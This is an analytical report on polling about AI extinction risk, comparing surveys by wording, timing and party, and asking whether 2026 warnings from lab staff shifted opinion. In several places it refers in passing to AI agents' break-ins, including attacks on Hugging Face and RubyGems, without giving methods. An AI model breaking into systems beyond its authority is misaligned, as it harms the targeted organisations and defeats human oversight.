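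Quinnipiac University asks in telephone polls whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The share answering "more harm" rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). The March survey of 1,397 adults had a margin of error of 3.3 points, so the 11-point rise is too large to put down to chance. Some of the rise came from people making up their minds, because the share with no opinion fell from 18 to 11 per cent. But the share expecting more good than harm also fell, from 38 to 34 per cent.

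The Quinnipiac University Poll asked again in September and got 53 per cent, which its report *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as little changed.

Beliefs about what AI can do have also changed. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans saying that AI is worse than people fell 7 points for driving a car and 5 points for giving medical advice (Gallup, 2026). Most of those who changed their minds now think AI is about as good as people at these tasks. Americans still rated AI below people on every task Gallup asked about in both years. These ratings are far from the first step in the argument for doom, which requires AI to exceed people in the abilities that bring power.

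### Britain

There is less evidence from outside the United States, and most of it is British. Since 2016, YouGov has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. In 2016, 5 per cent chose robots or AI. The share rose by ten points between early 2022 and 2023, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023).

This question ranks dangers against one another, so someone who doesn't expect extinction might still choose AI, perhaps because they have stopped worrying about an asteroid. The rise in Britain did come at about the same time as the jump in Pew's American figures, before YouGov's American series reached its low point.

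YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings about AI in September 2026. On 10 September, YouGov had also asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026). A single poll result on that question can't show whether concern has changed.

Ipsos (2026) reported the same month that anxiety about technology in Britain had reached a record level, based on early results from the tenth edition of its Global Trends survey. This finding covers technology as a whole, so it may reflect feelings about phones or social media as much as AI.

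In Britain, Perez and Dutta (2025) found that people with right-wing views were more likely than others to see the benefits of a range of AI uses. This resembles the American pattern of 2026, but it comes from one survey and does not show whether the views of the British left and right are diverging.

GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, an earlier review of American and British polling, describes the evidence on change over time as mixed.

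### Before and after July 2026

Most of the growth in general worry came before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July 2026. Pew's national figure had reached its present level by 2023, and Quinnipiac's by March 2026. Quinnipiac's figure fell 2 points between March and September, which is within the margin of error, so there was no clear effect from the break-ins or the September warnings. Perhaps people who already thought AI would do more harm than good had no way to say they now held that view more strongly.

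The rise among liberals is harder to date. YouGov's comparison runs from 2023 to September 2026, so it can't show how much of the rise came after July. The spring 2026 survey gives some idea, although its published results are by party and vote, not ideology. In that survey, 52 per cent of Democrats, 48 per cent of Republicans and 38 per cent of independents were concerned about extinction. The groups were small enough that the difference between the two parties could be due to chance.

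The figure was also 52 per cent among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, and 47 per cent among Trump voters. If liberals felt then as Harris voters did, about half of their 19-point rise would already have happened by the beginning of April, days before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The remaining 9 points would be about as large as the margin of error. If liberals were more worried than other Harris voters, as they may well have been, even less of the rise came later.

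The shift in trust that Rutgers measured had happened by August, so the parties' general views of AI were probably moving apart before lab staff gave their warnings in September. But these surveys can't show whether the split over extinction began before the break-ins became known in July.

Surveying the same people repeatedly would be a better test. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 Americans its main questions about AI in February and March 2026, and asked 1,320, mostly the same people, in June and July. A third round would show which of them changed their minds after the summer.

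## Why do polls on AI and extinction give such different numbers?

In early June 2026, 27 per cent of American voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, according to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The previous October, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) had found that almost twice as many, 53 per cent, thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73 per cent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

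Most of the difference between these polls must come from how pollsters asked their questions. Sampling error is too small to explain gaps this large, at about 3 points either way in the Yahoo/YouGov poll. The change in opinion was also too small, since concern about extinction rose by only about 2 points between June 2025 and April 2026 on a question YouGov repeated.

Two other polls appeared in the week after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll by the London firm Public First for the news site Politico, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the network's own poll. In the table, quotation marks show exact wording from the pollsters or news reports.

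| Poll | Dates and sample | What people were asked | Answers in the total | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025; 1,770 adults | How likely is it that "AI will destroy humanity" "at some point in the future"? | Very likely 20%, somewhat likely 34% | 53% (after rounding) |
| The Argument | 29 May – 3 June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | Likely | 27% |
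| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | "Almost certain" 17%, "significant" 20%, moderate 26% | 63% |
| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026; Americans | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Worried | "Most" |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026; adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival"? | Very concerned 38%, somewhat concerned 35% | 73% |

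Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) also takes its figure from the Politico poll. Other outlets rounded the same total up to two-thirds, so a reader could easily mistake one poll for two. Some headlines also exaggerated the result. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) was about this poll, but Public First had asked how big the risk was, not how people felt about it. The largest group in that majority had called the risk moderate.

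### Which answers count?

A poll that offers several degrees of worry can produce several accurate headline figures, depending on which answers the pollster adds together. In the Politico poll, 17 per cent of Americans thought the destruction of humanity almost certain, 37 per cent thought the risk at least significant, and 63 per cent thought it at least moderate.

Something can also be a "risk" without being "likely". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent could reasonably call that a moderate or even a significant risk, but would hardly call extinction likely. Many of the people in Politico's 63 per cent may therefore agree with the voters who told The Argument that extinction was not likely, and with the AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent.

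Quinnipiac used softer wording than any other pollster, because something can potentially threaten human survival without ever ending it, as nuclear weapons have for decades. YouGov's usual question is stricter and asks about AI ending the human race. When YouGov asked it in the same month as Quinnipiac's poll, even the figure for liberals was 12 points below Quinnipiac's figure for all adults. Wording may not be the only reason for the gap, because Quinnipiac polls by telephone, while YouGov uses an online panel and offers "not sure" as an answer.

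The word "concerned" is ambiguous. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, pointed out that people might use it to describe how probable they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. When YouGov asked separately about concern and likelihood in April 2023, the totals for AI were almost the same, at 46 per cent for concern and 44 per cent for likelihood. But 62 per cent thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity and only 42 per cent were concerned about it, so the two questions don't measure the same thing.

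Concern about human survival can also reflect fear of people misusing AI rather than of AI acting by itself. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. Since 73 per cent were concerned about survival, at least a quarter of the whole sample must have been concerned about survival but more worried about misuse than about autonomous AI.

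Even the way a poll describes AI can affect the results. In January 2023, Monmouth University described it as computers that can think for themselves, and only 9 per cent of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question and got 48 per cent. Rethink Priorities suspects that Monmouth's description made people imagine something more frightening, though Monmouth also offered fewer answer options. Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, similarly argues that people in different polls are not all judging the same "AI".

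### How soon, and compared with what?

The numbers depend partly on the period a question covers, and a question with no time limit covers the whole future. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 Americans and found that 9 per cent thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 per cent within 50 years. Both figures are far below the 44 per cent YouGov found that month without a time limit, though "moderately likely" may be a higher bar than YouGov's "somewhat likely".

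Distance in time may also explain an odd result in the Yahoo/YouGov poll. Although 53 per cent thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, only 32 per cent expected it to have a mostly negative effect on their own lives. At least 21 per cent of the sample must have given the first answer without the second, perhaps because they thought extinction would come after their own lifetimes.

Mentioning a danger can make people say they are concerned about it. In 2023, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the human race coming to an end before it named any causes, and 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned. When it then asked about particular causes, 66 per cent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity. These answers are inconsistent, because extinction by nuclear weapons is one way for the human race to end. AI researchers' answers about loss of control were inconsistent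 in the same way.

A weaker sign of the same effect appeared in 2026. Early that year, 41 per cent of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, while 45 per cent said so about AI in the spring survey. AI is a technology, so the first figure should be at least as high as the second, but chance could easily produce a 4-point difference.

The 2023 survey also suggests roughly how many people will say they are concerned about almost any danger a pollster names. A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that aliens would invade and wipe out humanity, and 10 per cent were concerned about all nine dangers on the list. Concern about AI was well above that level, at 46 per cent, but not all of it can reflect a settled view about AI.

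Fewer people name AI when they have to choose between threats. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55 per cent, followed by climate change with 34, a pandemic with 26 and an asteroid with 22. Only 16 per cent picked AI, and 2 per cent picked aliens. Two months earlier, 43 per cent had said they were concerned about extinction from AI when YouGov asked its usual question. Both results can be right, since someone concerned about five dangers can pick only three. When Rethink Priorities allowed just one choice in 2023, 4 per cent picked AI and 42 per cent picked nuclear war.

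Making people choose between threats can change which party looks more worried about AI. In the August 2025 survey, 18 per cent of Republicans and 12 per cent of Democrats picked AI. More than half of the Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12 per cent of Republicans. The 6-point gap on AI may be due to chance, but Rethink Priorities had found a similar pattern, with 6 per cent of Republicans and 3 per cent of Democrats choosing AI. On YouGov's question about AI alone, liberals are now much more worried than conservatives.

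### Agreeing with everything

Some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. The Yahoo/YouGov poll probably contains a good deal of it. The question listed five predictions about AI, and a majority thought each one likely. 61 per cent said AI would probably never surpass human intelligence, while 63 per cent said it would probably become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. The two figures total 124 per cent, so at least 24 per cent of the sample thought both were likely.

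A person could defend holding both views, because a machine might escape human control without being cleverer than people. But a quarter of Americans are unlikely to have had that argument in mind. The question also lacked the "not sure" option that many others in the survey had, so people without an opinion had to pick a side.

The same people's answers to another question are harder to defend. Only 47 per cent thought AI would have a mostly negative effect on humanity as a whole, so at least 6 per cent of the sample thought AI would probably destroy humanity but did not call its effect mostly negative.

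The 53 per cent figure probably overstates what Americans believe, but nobody can say by how much. To find out, a pollster would have to put the Yahoo/YouGov question to a random half of one sample and The Argument's question to the other half. Comparing separate polls can't show how much of the difference comes from a missing "not sure" option and how much from a phrase such as "destroy humanity", which some people may take to mean ruining society rather than killing everyone.

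### Does it matter to voters?

People can believe a danger is real and still give it little thought. In mid-2026, extinction from AI ranked very low in salience, which is how much an issue matters to someone compared with other issues. In The Argument's poll, 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI.

That leaves about 2 per cent of voters who both thought extinction likely and named AI, or roughly 7 per cent of those who expected extinction. Among other voters, about 5 per cent named it. The 7 and 5 per cent figures are very approximate because of rounding, but people who expected AI to end humanity seem to have been hardly more likely than others to treat it as a political priority.

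The Argument's title goes too far in concluding that these voters "don't care". Someone who can name only two issues may choose rent and healthcare because those are urgent now, or may doubt that any politician could do much about AI. Still, the result suggests that many people don't hold the belief firmly. In April 2023, for example, Rethink Priorities found that 72 per cent of respondents worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. Expecting AI to do more harm than good overall was more closely linked to daily worry than expecting extinction was.

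Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks opinion could move quickly if the danger stopped being theoretical. Jain compares this to the overturning of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights in the United States. Overturning it was unpopular in advance, but polls did not show how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court did it. The AI poll ended several weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so it can't show whether the summer's break-ins had any such effect.

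AI seemed to be becoming a bigger political issue, though not necessarily because of extinction risk. In a poll reported by Gizmodo, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but had gained more in importance than any other. By October, data centres were prominent in major midterm races, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

### What do people want done?

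Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News also concluded that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Other polls found more support for stopping, mainly because they offered fewer alternatives. Someone who would prefer a slowdown may well support a pause if the poll doesn't offer a slowdown. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent agreed that AI was already "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 per cent wanted development to continue because of its benefits. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. The highest of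 these figures is also the oldest, from the autumn of 2025, so growing alarm can't explain why they differ.

The answers a poll offers seem to affect its results more than the arguments in the question. In April 2023, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57 per cent with no arguments, 61 per cent when the question mentioned the technology leaders calling for a pause, and 60 per cent when it added their critics' case. Each version went to only about 330 people, so the experiment could have missed an effect of several points. Rethink Priorities let people say they were neutral. A fifth of its respondents did, and 51 per cent supported a pause.

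Support for a slower pace varies much less from poll to poll. Ortutay and Sanders report that 64 per cent of Americans in an AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully to manage its risks and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten preferred the careful approach.

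Americans also want more regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that voters chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative offered. These questions mostly leave out what regulation might cost respondents, such as higher prices, so the results probably overstate how firmly people would support it.

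People can want a slowdown without fearing extinction. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten respondents thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was job losses, including his own, and imagined self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night.

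### Which findings survive a change of wording?

The polls in the table don't reliably show that most Americans expect AI to wipe out humanity. Only the Yahoo/YouGov poll supports that claim, and it has clear signs of people agreeing with everything. It is safer to claim that most Americans see at least some danger, as both the Politico and Quinnipiac polls show. Even so, YouGov's stricter question still didn't get a majority in spring 2026.

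The share of people who give the most alarmed answer about likelihood varies much less than the totals. In April 2023, 17 per cent of Americans told YouGov that AI was "very likely" to end humanity. In October 2025, 20 per cent chose "very likely" in the Yahoo/YouGov poll, and in September 2026, 17 per cent told Politico's pollsters that the danger was "almost certain". None of these questions set a deadline. Most of the difference between polls comes from people with milder views, who move between "moderate", "somewhat likely" and "not very likely" as the wording changes. Some of the most alarmed answers may be careless too, though, and a question about the next ten years would probably get fewer alarmed answers.

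Polls also show concern across party lines. In Politico's poll, 70 per cent of Kamala Harris voters and 60 per cent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, and Landymore notes that the two groups were equally likely to call it almost certain. They differed more over what to do. Harris voters preferred pausing development to continuing it by 58 to 28 per cent, while Trump voters were almost evenly divided, at 44 to 40.

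AI's rank among the possible causes of extinction was stable across three surveys, all taken before the break-ins of 2026. It came fifth in YouGov's 2023 ranking by concern, fifth among the specific dangers Rethink Priorities listed that same month, and fifth when YouGov asked people in August 2025 to choose up to three causes.

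## Did the labs' statements cause the change in public opinion?

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had warned for years that AI might kill everyone, but few people outside the field noticed. His September 2026 post was no blunter than his 2022 talk, yet Newton reported on 10 September that the post had drawn 41 million views. His message had hardly changed, so different circumstances probably explain the greater attention.

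View counts measure how much attention a warning got, but not whether it persuaded anyone. X counts how often a post appears on a screen, so a warning could reach 41 million views without changing anybody's mind.

### Why did the later warning spread?

The simplest difference is that in 2026 Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which was already spreading. But another Anthropic researcher had already quit over safety in February 2026, distressed by the pace of progress, and left to study poetry. That resignation caused only what Newton calls "a minor stir". Newton, who writes about AI for a living, at first thought little of Coxon's post because so many people had said similar things before.

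In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) says earlier warnings had little effect because the public was not yet receptive. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face and AI's breakthroughs in mathematics had changed that by September, so a similar warning then spread alarm. Newton gives an overlapping explanation, citing the break-ins, Anthropic's rise to a valuation of $965 billion, and a general turn in public opinion against AI. Both men wrote within three days of Coxon's post, before any poll could test their explanations.

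Fame and money alone don't explain much. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were already well known when they signed the statement on extinction risk in May 2023, and Anthropic was a large company by the time of the February resignation.

Dislike of AI doesn't explain the change by itself either. By the measure that McClain and Park report, general concern about AI was no higher in late June 2026 than in 2023. If that concern were enough, Hubinger's warnings should have been able to spread at any time in those three years. The concern may have become more political, though, as data centres became an issue in the midterm elections and young people worried more about jobs.

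The break-ins and the most striking results in mathematics came between February and September, which fits Lambert's account. It is hard to say whether the break-ins or the mathematics mattered more, because a break-in also demonstrates ability. Someone alarmed by the Hugging Face attack may have been reacting to what the agents did, or to the discovery that AI could do it.

The two resignations also differed in other ways. Coxon accused two companies of gambling with people's lives, and a senior colleague who still worked at one of them publicly agreed. Publicity also helped. Lambert notes that the Wall Street Journal had arranged an exclusive story with Coxon beforehand and that Daniel Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. He suspects that Coxon also told safety campaigners in advance, but he doubts that anyone expected the post to travel so far. One resignation that spread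 and one that did not are too few cases to tell how much each factor contributed.

### What changed first?

Warnings do alarm some people directly. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes Molly Kinder, who was walking home after dropping her children at school when she read AI insiders' posts about extinction and stopped in the street. To find out how many people reacted like this, and whether the alarm lasted, we need surveys that asked the same question before and after a warning.

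| Pollster and question | Earlier figure | Later figure | What came in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, concerned about extinction | 46%, 3 April 2023 | 43%, 20 November 2023 | The extinction statement signed by the heads of three labs |
| YouGov, same question | 37%, March 2025 | 43%, June 2025 | "AI 2027"; Anthropic's first ASL-3 safeguards |
| YouGov, same question | 43%, June 2025 | 45%, 31 March – 2 April 2026 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
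| Quinnipiac University Poll, AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, published 30 September 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, the break-ins and the September warnings |
| YouGov, liberals concerned about extinction | 42%, 2023 | 61%, September 2026 | All of these events |

The 2023 statement is the best test of whether lab leaders' words alone can change public opinion, since no AI system had yet broken into another company. Concern was slightly lower in November than in April, and a year later MarketingProfs reported that it had dropped to 36 per cent. The statement may have had a brief effect that faded before November, but it did not start a lasting rise in concern.

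Concern rose in the spring of 2025, when Anthropic announced that it could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4, but probably not many Americans heard about this. Fear for their own jobs doesn't obviously explain the rise either, because YouGov found that the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell over the same months. The warnings and break-ins of 2026 came too late to have caused the 2025 rise.

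There is little evidence that the labs' warnings changed public opinion in September 2026. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) argues that the warnings "did move the numbers", and cites the Politico poll in which 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Interviewing began on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, so the poll caught people at the height of the news. But the only earlier figure of this kind in the SmarterArticles piece is 53 per cent, from a 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll that asked a different question.

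SmarterArticles also argues that people's behaviour did not change. Its examples include a February protest in London that drew about 300 people and a March Gallup survey of Americans' worries. Both came before the September warnings, so neither can show how people responded to them.

Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after the labs' statements, and the share expecting AI to do more harm than good barely changed, so a large effect on people's general view of AI is unlikely. This is weak evidence about fear of extinction, because someone can start to fear that AI will kill everyone one day while still finding it useful at work. Concern about extinction had both risen and fallen since 2023, although Newton wrote in September that public sentiment was "only really moving in one direction".

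Public opinion may also influence the statements. Politicians and lab staff can see that the public is uneasy about AI, and may speak out partly because they expect people to listen. Lambert thinks some of the politicians who took up the issue were joining a cause that was already growing. So even if concern and warnings had risen together, this wouldn't show that the warnings came first.

### How can people nobody trusts be persuasive?

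In September the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies. Three per cent said "a lot", 21 per cent "some", 29 per cent "not so much" and 45 per cent "none at all". In the same sample, 73 per cent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47 per cent both distrusted the leaders and shared the worry those leaders had expressed.

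One explanation is that people believe a speaker they distrust when that speaker seems to be going against self-interest. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) cites a 2017 study by Adam Berinsky, which found that corrections of false rumours work better when they come from an unlikely partisan source. The paper's example is the head of a fossil-fuel company correcting misinformation about climate change.

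This can be reasonable. Suppose a listener thinks a company would call its product safe 95 per cent of the time if it were safe and 80 per cent of the time if it were dangerous. Reassurance from the company then barely lowers the listener's odds of danger, multiplying them by 80/95, or about 0.84. A warning multiplies them by 20/5, or 4. The more a listener expects companies to reassure people whatever the facts, the less reassurance counts and the more a warning does.

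The argument fails for anyone who thinks warnings help sell AI, because the company would then have a reason to warn people whether or not the danger was real. Landymore reports that 26 per cent of Americans in the Politico poll called the leaders' warnings a marketing stunt, while SmarterArticles reports that about half thought the leaders believed them. Many people therefore seem to distrust AI executives in general but think they are sincere in these warnings.

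People who distrust the companies, thinking them greedy and careless, also have a reason to fear what they build, and might have given Quinnipiac the same answers if no executive had warned of any danger. Besides, Coxon and Hubinger are researchers, not company leaders, and Coxon had just quit. Quinnipiac didn't ask how much people trust researchers.

### What happens when researchers vary the message or the messenger?

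An experiment can directly measure a messenger's effect by giving randomly chosen groups the same warning from different people. No published experiment appears to have done this with a lab insider's warning about extinction. YouGov's 2023 experiment on a pause in AI development came fairly close, but its groups were too small to show whether mentioning the technology leaders who supported a pause made a difference.

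*Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* reports an experiment that varied who had supposedly issued labels warning readers about the accuracy of online content. The source had only a weak effect on trust overall, but among people who distrusted news organisations, labels attributed to an AI worked better than all the others. People who trusted the news responded no better to the AI than to other sources. Similarly, a lab researcher's warning about extinction could persuade people who ignore professors or journalists. But believing a label on a dubious post is a much smaller step than believing that humanity is in danger.

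*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* tested real media items on 500 Americans and Dutch people in ten groups of 50. The items included a video of Elon Musk, a CNN report on the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning, and articles from Vox and Salon. Participants answered questions about threats to humanity before and after. Depending on the item, between 26 and 64 per cent of them gave AI more prominence afterwards, with an average of 40 per cent. These results can't show how much the messenger mattered, because Musk and Hawking didn't say the same things. The percentages also overstate the effect, because they count everyone whose answers rose, and some answers rise by chance when people are asked the same question twice. The researchers did not test how long the changes lasted.

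Argument can change people's minds without a lab's authority or a break-in. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it, while 20 per cent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The whole group's median estimate afterwards was 70 per cent, assuming nobody restrains AI development.

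That median is far above any figure from a survey of AI researchers, partly because the people in this sample chose to spend an evening on the subject. Kestin and Soares report no comparison group that heard a different talk, and Soares co-wrote both the book and the study. If the contrast between newcomers and experts holds more widely, the September warnings should have had the most effect on people who had never thought about the subject. The posts reached many such people for the first time.

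Convincing people of a danger may not make them act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that messages about extinction had the least potential to mobilise them, in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death and don't relate extinction stories to their own lives. The researchers ran the test before the summer of 2026, at a time when extinction stories did not yet include real break-ins.

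Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which used headlines about extinction without varying who gave the warning, also raised concern modestly. These studies make it plausible that the September statements worried some people, at least for a while. None of them can show how much of any change in the national polls came from the labs' statements.

### Did people follow their parties?

Liberals and conservatives could read the same posts by Coxon and Hubinger, so the warnings alone don't explain why concern about extinction rose by 19 points among liberals and not at all among conservatives. Party leaders' influence might explain the difference. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that most people take their views on complicated issues from politicians and other prominent figures instead of working through the details. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a study of opinion on immigration,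 summarises later research showing that these "elite cues" tend to work best when the issue is complex, when people know or care little about it, and when the politician seems to share their beliefs. People also reject expert advice more often when politicians they like dispute it.

Extinction from AI fits those conditions well, since it is a complex subject that few voters rank as a priority. The cues were also fairly clear. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September. On 11 September President Trump said that extinction did not worry him, according to SmarterArticles, and he called the idea a hoax three days later. But the Republican senator Josh Hawley was attacking OpenAI's conduct.

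Many Republicans had not absorbed Trump's position on AI. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, found that 77 per cent of Republicans approved of how he was doing his job, but only 40 per cent approved of his AI policy and 42 per cent were unsure about it. Asked what mattered most to them about AI, 73 per cent of Republicans chose safety and 18 per cent innovation, compared with 80 and 10 per cent of Democrats. Trump's words may have kept conservatives from worrying about extinction, but they did not persuade most of them to put innovation first.

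Timing is also a problem for an explanation based on September's speeches, because some partisan division was probably opening before Sanders announced the bill or Trump mentioned a hoax. Clearer Thinking found in October 2025 that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. In early 2026, YouGov found that 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. That gap is about as large as the margin of error for groups of the usual size, but it is consistent with Democrats' growing distrust of AI, which Rutgers University had measured by August.

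Democrats may have been reacting against Trump for longer than that. He had supported the AI industry, and *Trump and AI* found that 86 per cent of Democrats disapproved of his AI policy. But 95 per cent disapproved of his performance as president, so their disapproval of his AI policy may have had little to do with AI.

Independents offer a rough check because they have no party leader to follow. In YouGov's survey of 18–21 September, 45 per cent of them called AI's risks very serious, closer to the Democrats' figure than to the Republicans'. That suggests something was lowering Republicans' concern. In the spring, though, independents had been the least concerned about extinction of the three groups, so the pattern may depend on the question.

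Party cues also can't explain increases in countries with different politicians. YouGov reported growing worry about AI's impact in Britain after the same week of warnings. American party cues can explain, at most, why news affected two groups differently. They don't show whether the news that changed opinion was a warning, a break-in or something else.

Trump's dismissal did not convince most voters either. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), a majority thought both his administration and Congress were taking AI's risks too lightly, though that majority may include few Republicans.

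### How could a study separate warnings from incidents?

People learned of most of the summer's break-ins from the labs, so any study has to separate the effect of the incidents from the effect of the labs' statements. OpenAI's disclosure in July, for example, was both a statement by a lab and news of an incident. The attack on RubyGems is a useful exception, because outside researchers uncovered it and OpenAI played it down. If that attack worried people as much as the one OpenAI called a warning shot, the labs' warnings probably added little to public concern.

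A survey experiment could separate the two by randomly dividing people into four groups. One would read a factual account of a break-in, another a warning from a lab researcher, a third both, and the last neither. If *W* is 1 for people who read the warning and *I* is 1 for people who read about the incident, then the share who are concerned is

*a* + *bW* + *cI* + *dWI*.

Here *a* is the share who would be concerned anyway, *b* is the effect of the warning alone, *c* is the effect of the incident alone, and *d* is what the warning adds for people who also know about the incident. Lambert's idea about damp ground implies that *b* is small and *d* is large. To test the explanation about self-interest, the researchers could also attribute the warning to an Anthropic employee in some versions and to a university professor in others.

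If about half of people are concerned, such an experiment would need roughly 3,100 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 5 points from the warning. Detecting a value of 5 points for *d* would take four times as many, about 12,500, because it means comparing the differences between four smaller groups. Many participants would already have heard about the real events, which would make the effects look smaller than they were.

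Surveys taken at the right times would show what happened outside an experiment. Nearly seven weeks passed between OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July and Jakub Pachocki's essay on 6 September. A pollster who asked the same people about extinction in early July, late August and late September could compare the change after the break-ins with the change after the warnings. The Annenberg panel comes close, but its second round ended in July. The Argument's poll of voters about extinction, taken seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, also provides a baseline. Repeating its question now would show how much opinion has changed since June, but not which event caused the change.
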